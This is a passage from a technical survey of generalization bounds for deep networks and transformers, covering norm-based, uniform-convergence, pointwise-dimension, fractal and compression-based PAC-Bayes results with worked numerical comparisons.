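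If all $L$ matrices have rank $k$, the number of examples needed is of order $mkL^2$, compared with $m^2L^2$ from counting all the weights. For ten layers of width 1,000 and rank 10, that is one million instead of 100 million. Ledent and colleagues can also replace part of the product of norms with the lengths of the vectors that occur inside the network on the training data, which are usually much smaller.

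*Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (Sakai and Imaizumi, 2026) extends this to transformers, the architecture behind current language models, in which each layer mixes information between positions in a text. The paper treats a simplified transformer with one attention head per layer and no residual connections. The user may choose $q$ after training, separately for every matrix. With $L$ layers, hidden vectors of $N$ numbers and limits only on the spectral norms, the bound's leading factor is $N\sqrt L$, which is then divided by $\sqrt n$. An earlier norm-based bound by Edelman and colleagues has $N L^{3/2}K^L$ instead, where $K$ depends on the spectral norms. For $L=12$, $N=768$ and $K=2$, the new factor is about 2,700 and the old one about 130 million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound would need about seven million training sequences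 to fall below 1, and the old one about $10^{16}$. Seven million is a third of the number of weights in the layers, so for these values the new bound amounts to parameter counting.

On the BERT Miniatures, a family of small published language models, the resulting complexity measure grew more slowly with depth and width than the one from Edelman and colleagues. The best choice was $q=0$ for every matrix in every model, so the intermediate values of $q$ that distinguish the theorem were never used. Sakai and Imaizumi say that the complete bounds are probably vacuous for these models.

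Faster rates don't solve this. *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses offset Rademacher complexity to bound a transformer's excess risk by a term of order $\ln N(r)/n$ plus an approximation error, in place of $\sqrt{\ln N(r)/n}$. But if the entropy $\ln N(r)$ is larger than $n$, both expressions exceed 1. Explicit constants can make the bounds much larger. *Learning Theory of Transformers* (2026) bounds the entropy of two-layer transformers by the number of weights times a logarithm, which it gives in full. For sequences of 100 tokens, 100 numbers per token, weights up to 10 and a radius of 0.01, the logarithm is about 198. Listing all networks with 32-bit weights gives an entropy of only 22 per weight.

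### Bounds that grow with the sample

A large bound might still help explain generalization if it shrank as the sample grew, as the test error does. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested this. They trained networks with five layers of width 1,024 on MNIST samples of different sizes, updating the weights after every example, until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell like $n^{-0.43}$, while the bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a similar one by Neyshabur and colleagues grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. With ten times as much data, the error fell by a factor of 2.7 and the bounds rose by a factor of at least 4.8.

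The norms were the cause, since the product of spectral norms grew in proportion to $n$ and the distance between the trained and initial weights grew at least like $n^{0.4}$. Measuring distance from a point other than the initial weights would not help, because networks trained from the same starting point on two separate samples also moved further apart as the samples grew. Larger batches, in which each update averages over more examples, gave better behaviour.

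One possible explanation is that the network's outputs have bumps around the training points, which would make the margins there unrepresentative. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), reports no strong evidence that this is the cause and attributes the problem to uniform convergence itself.

Uniform convergence can fail for a linear classifier, even on the hypotheses that gradient descent finds. Let the label $y$ be $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each input has one signal coordinate, equal to $y/\sqrt{2n}$, and $D$ noise coordinates, which form a Gaussian vector $g$ of mean squared length 1. One step of gradient descent on the logistic loss, starting from zero, gives weights proportional to the average of $y_ix_i$ over the $n$ training examples. Ignoring the constant factor, the weight on the signal is $1/\sqrt{2n}$ and the weights on the noise are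 $v=\frac1n\sum_iy_ig_i$.

On a new example, the signal adds $1/(2n)$ to the margin and the noise adds a random amount with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{nD}$. With 10,000 examples and four million noise coordinates, the standard deviation is a tenth of the signal, so the classifier is almost never wrong.

Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example gives a new sample that is exactly as likely as the original. Training on it gives the noise weights $-v$, and the resulting classifier is just as good on new data. But on the original sample, its noise weights add about $-1/n$ to every margin, twice the size of the signal, so it gets all 10,000 training examples wrong. Any class that contains gradient descent's outputs on typical samples contains such a classifier, so the class's largest absolute gap is close to 1.

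Nagarajan and Kolter prove that, for an overparameterized linear classifier and two types of wide neural network, a two-sided uniform bound is at least about $1-\varepsilon$, even if it covers only the outputs of gradient descent with test error at most $\varepsilon$.

### Replies to Nagarajan and Kolter

The problematic classifier in the linear example has high training error and low test error, which is the opposite of overfitting. A one-sided bound, which limits only the expected loss minus the training loss, would not have to account for it. Nagarajan and Kolter reply that nearly all existing proofs of uniform convergence bound the gap in both directions, and that PAC-Bayes bounds also become nearly vacuous in their settings. This is a strong objection to existing methods, but it doesn't rule out a one-sided proof.

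Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy replied in 2020 that uniform convergence can still work if applied to a simpler substitute for the learned classifier. In the linear example, the substitute sets the noise weights to zero. It is a single fixed classifier, so its generalization gap is easy to bound, and it agrees with the learned one on almost all new data. Such a substitute is difficult to find for a real network, where nobody can identify the noise weights.

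The theorems also leave open whether uniform convergence works for gradient descent with explicit regularization, such as a penalty on large weights. They show only that uniform convergence can fail. The measurements on MNIST show that particular norm bounds perform poorly on real networks, but they can't show that every uniform bound would.

### The neighbourhood of one trained network

Li and Xu avoid a single worst-case value by giving each hypothesis its own complexity. Fix a prior $P$ on the class before seeing the data, and let $B(h,\varepsilon)$ contain the hypotheses whose generalization gaps differ from that of $h$ by at most $\varepsilon$. The pointwise dimension of $h$ at scale $\varepsilon$ is

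$$\ln\frac1{P(B(h,\varepsilon))} .$$

This is the whole logarithm at a finite radius, whereas the usual pointwise dimension is the rate at which it grows as the radius shrinks. Li and Xu prove that for losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ satisfies

$$X_h\le K\left(\inf_{0\le\varepsilon\le2}\left\{\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(B(h,\varepsilon)))}n}\right\}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2\ln(2n)/\delta)}n}\right),$$

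where $X_h$ is the gap and $K$ is a constant. The idea of the proof is short. Apply a PAC-Bayes bound to the prior restricted to the ball, whose relative entropy from $P$ is exactly the pointwise dimension. This bounds the average gap in the ball, and the gap of $h$ is at most $\varepsilon$ larger. They also prove a version that sums over scales, in the same spirit as the theorem of Hu and Simchi-Levi.

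In the linear example, the pointwise dimension is at most $\ln 2$ if half of the prior mass is on the classifier that ignores the noise. That classifier and the learned one both make no errors on the training sample, and their expected losses are almost equal. A tiny ball around the learned classifier therefore has mass at least $1/2$. Choosing this prior requires knowing which coordinate carries the signal.

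For a network, Li and Xu bound the mass of the ball using the features, the vectors that one layer passes to the next. They change the weights of one layer at a time and add up the effects, which gives the total effect exactly, without a linear approximation. Changing the weights of layer $l$ by $\Delta_l$ affects the training outputs only through $\Delta_lF_{l-1}$, where the columns of $F_{l-1}$ are the incoming features of the training examples. If these features lie close to a few directions, most weight changes have almost no effect on the training outputs.

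The effective rank of layer $l$ is the number of eigenvalues $\lambda$ of $F_{l-1}F_{l-1}^\top$ that satisfy

$$LM_l^2\lambda\rho^2\ge\frac{n\varepsilon^2}2,$$

where $M_l$ limits how much the later layers amplify a change and $\rho$ is the size of the weights. If layer $l$ has width $d_l$ and effective rank $k_l$, then up to logarithms the pointwise dimension is at most

$$\sum_{l=1}^L(d_l+d_{l-1})\,k_l .$$

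Each of the $d_l$ neurons needs one weight per active direction, which gives the term $d_lk_l$. The other term, $d_{l-1}k_l$, comes from specifying the active directions, which aren't known when the prior is chosen. The total, including its logarithms, is called the Riemannian dimension. For two layers of width 4,096 and 15 active directions, the sum without logarithms is about 123,000, while the matrix between the layers has 16.8 million weights.

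### The measured dimensions

Li and Xu trained fully connected networks with nine hidden layers on MNIST, varying the width of the last seven layers, and residual networks (ResNets) of different depths on CIFAR-10. The table's last column gives the square root of the dimension divided by $n$, which is the main term of the bound without its constant.

| Network | Gap | Weights (millions) | Riemannian dimension (millions) | $\sqrt{\text{dimension}/n}$ |
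|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, width 64 | 0.021 | 6.0 | 64 | 33 |
| MNIST, width 512 | 0.019 | 8.4 | 53 | 30 |
| MNIST, width 4,096 | 0.021 | 115 | 48 | 28 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.075 | 0.27 | 8.8 | 13 |
| ResNet-56 | 0.064 | 0.85 | 5.2 | 10 |
| ResNet-110 | 0.058 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 7 |

The dimension tends to fall as the networks get larger, whereas parameter counts and VC bounds rise. For the widest MNIST network, it is over 400 times smaller than the VC bound. It also fell by orders of magnitude during training. Still, all the bounds are vacuous, and in every network except the widest one the dimension exceeds the number of weights. (The dimension includes logarithmic factors, and the number of weights doesn't.)

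In the widest MNIST network, the later hidden layers each have between 12 and 59 active directions out of 4,096. The inputs have 704, and the first two hidden layers have 2,048 and 1,009. These three account for over nine-tenths of the sum above, so the bound stays large despite the compression in the later layers.

The ResNet figures are less certain because Li and Xu saved memory by estimating the eigenvalues from a random projection to at most an eighth of the original dimension. Many of the reported ranks, such as 384 out of 3,072 and 2,048 out of 16,384, are exactly an eighth, the largest value the projection allows, so the true ranks of the smaller networks may be higher.

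In the deepest ResNets, by contrast, most layers have an effective rank of zero, including the input layer. Taken literally, this means setting the first layer's weights to zero would change the outputs by less than $\varepsilon$. Either $\varepsilon$ is very coarse or the calculation, which treats a ResNet as a plain fully connected network, doesn't describe the trained network. The calculation also replaces $M_l$ with the product of the later layers' spectral norms at the trained weights, which is a valid bound only if it also holds for nearby weights.

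### A condition nobody has verified

Li and Xu's unconditional theorem for networks uses both the features of the training examples and the average behaviour of features under the unknown data distribution, but their experiments use only the training features. Justifying this requires that, at every layer, the features of new data are not much larger than those of the training data in the active directions and stay below the resolution $\varepsilon$ in all other directions.

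Standard concentration results could establish this condition if the features were fixed in advance. But a network learns its features from the same examples, and it might compress those examples into a few directions while new examples spread out. The condition has to hold for all weights in a large ball and at all scales at once, so verifying it is also a uniform convergence problem. Li and Xu list this problem as open. They suggest that bounds on the tails of the features might be enough, or that algorithms could set aside part of the data to check the condition.

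### The dimension of the training path

Another approach measures the set of weights that training visits. Stochastic gradient descent keeps moving after the training loss has levelled off. If covering its path takes about $r^{-d}$ balls of radius $r$, the path's covering numbers grow like those of a class with $d$ parameters. This suggests a generalization gap of order $\sqrt{d\ln n/n}$, where $d$ may be far below the number of weights. A rigorous bound must also account for the path's dependence on the data, usually through an information term that is hard to compute.

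Şimşekli and colleagues proved bounds of this type in 2020 by modelling the algorithm as a continuous random process whose path is a fractal. In 2021, Birdal and colleagues estimated the path's dimension with persistent homology, which tracks how points join into clusters as the radius around each point grows, and found that it correlated with the generalization gap. A real training run visits only finitely many points, and the limiting dimension of a finite set is zero, so the dimension has to be estimated from a range of larger radii. Li and Xu object that the theory describes the whole path in the limit of small radii, while generalization depends on a finite scale and on the network that training returns. In 2024, Andreeva and colleagues replaced the limiting dimension with topological quantities computable for a finite set.

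Tan and colleagues re-examined the correlation in 2024 and found that much of it disappeared when they controlled for the learning rate and the batch size. These confounders affect both the estimated dimension and the gap, so the two can move together even if neither influences the other. The dimension also failed to predict the poor generalization of networks that started from deliberately bad initial weights.

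### Correlation with test error

In 2020, Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks, systematically varying settings such as width, depth, learning rate and batch size, and compared over 40 complexity measures with the generalization gap. Several norm-based measures, including ones built on products of spectral norms, tended to be higher for the networks that generalized better. Measures of how much random noise the weights can tolerate before the training error rises, which come from PAC-Bayes bounds, predicted the gap better.

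Later that year, Dziugaite and colleagues argued that averages over many settings can hide complete failures. A measure that explains generalization should predict the effects of changing both the width and the learning rate, for example. They looked at the worst cases instead and found that no measure was reliable in all of them.

By this standard the evidence for the Riemannian dimension is weak. It comes from seven networks on MNIST and six on CIFAR-10. On MNIST the dimension falls with every increase in width, but the generalization gap varies between 0.016 and 0.022 with no clear trend. On CIFAR-10 the dimension and the gap mostly fall together as depth increases, but only depth varies, so any quantity that falls with depth would correlate with the gap just as well.

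### Bounds below 1

Most bounds that are informative for large networks rely on compression or on PAC-Bayes with noisy weights. If a code fixed in advance describes the trained network in $b$ bits, the weighted union bound applies with weight $2^{-b}$. For 50,000 images, a bound of 0.5 requires a description of about 36,000 bits, or 4.5 kilobytes. Random labels for ten categories contain about 166,000 bits, and the description of a network that fits them must be at least that long, so its bound is above 1. Compression therefore separates real labels from random ones without using norms.

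Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first such result for a modern type of network in 2017. They added random noise to the weights of a network that sorts MNIST digits into two groups, and optimized the noise to make the PAC-Bayes bound small. The error bound was 16%, and the measured test error was 3%. In 2019 Zhou and colleagues compressed a network trained on ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, and proved an error of at most 96.5%, slightly better than guessing.

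Lotfi and colleagues improved the compression in 2022 by training networks in a random low-dimensional subspace of the weights and rounding the result. Their bounds on the error were 58% on CIFAR-10 and 93.5% on ImageNet. When they used part of the training data to choose the prior, the bounds fell to 17% and 41%. These lower bounds are also valid, but they explain less, because most of the learning may already have happened in choosing the prior.

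The same approach has also been applied to language models. In 2024 Lotfi and colleagues bounded the loss of a compressed model with 124 million parameters at about 12.1 bits per token on new documents, compared with 15.6 bits for uniform guessing. In a second paper that year they counted individual tokens as data points, which makes $n$ far larger, and obtained non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters. The second guarantee is narrower because it covers newly sampled next tokens after the contexts in the training text, but not new documents. Finzi and colleagues showed in 2025 that such bounds can improve with scale. When the training text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the number of parameters per token stays constant, while the variance of the loss and the error from rounding the weights both fall.
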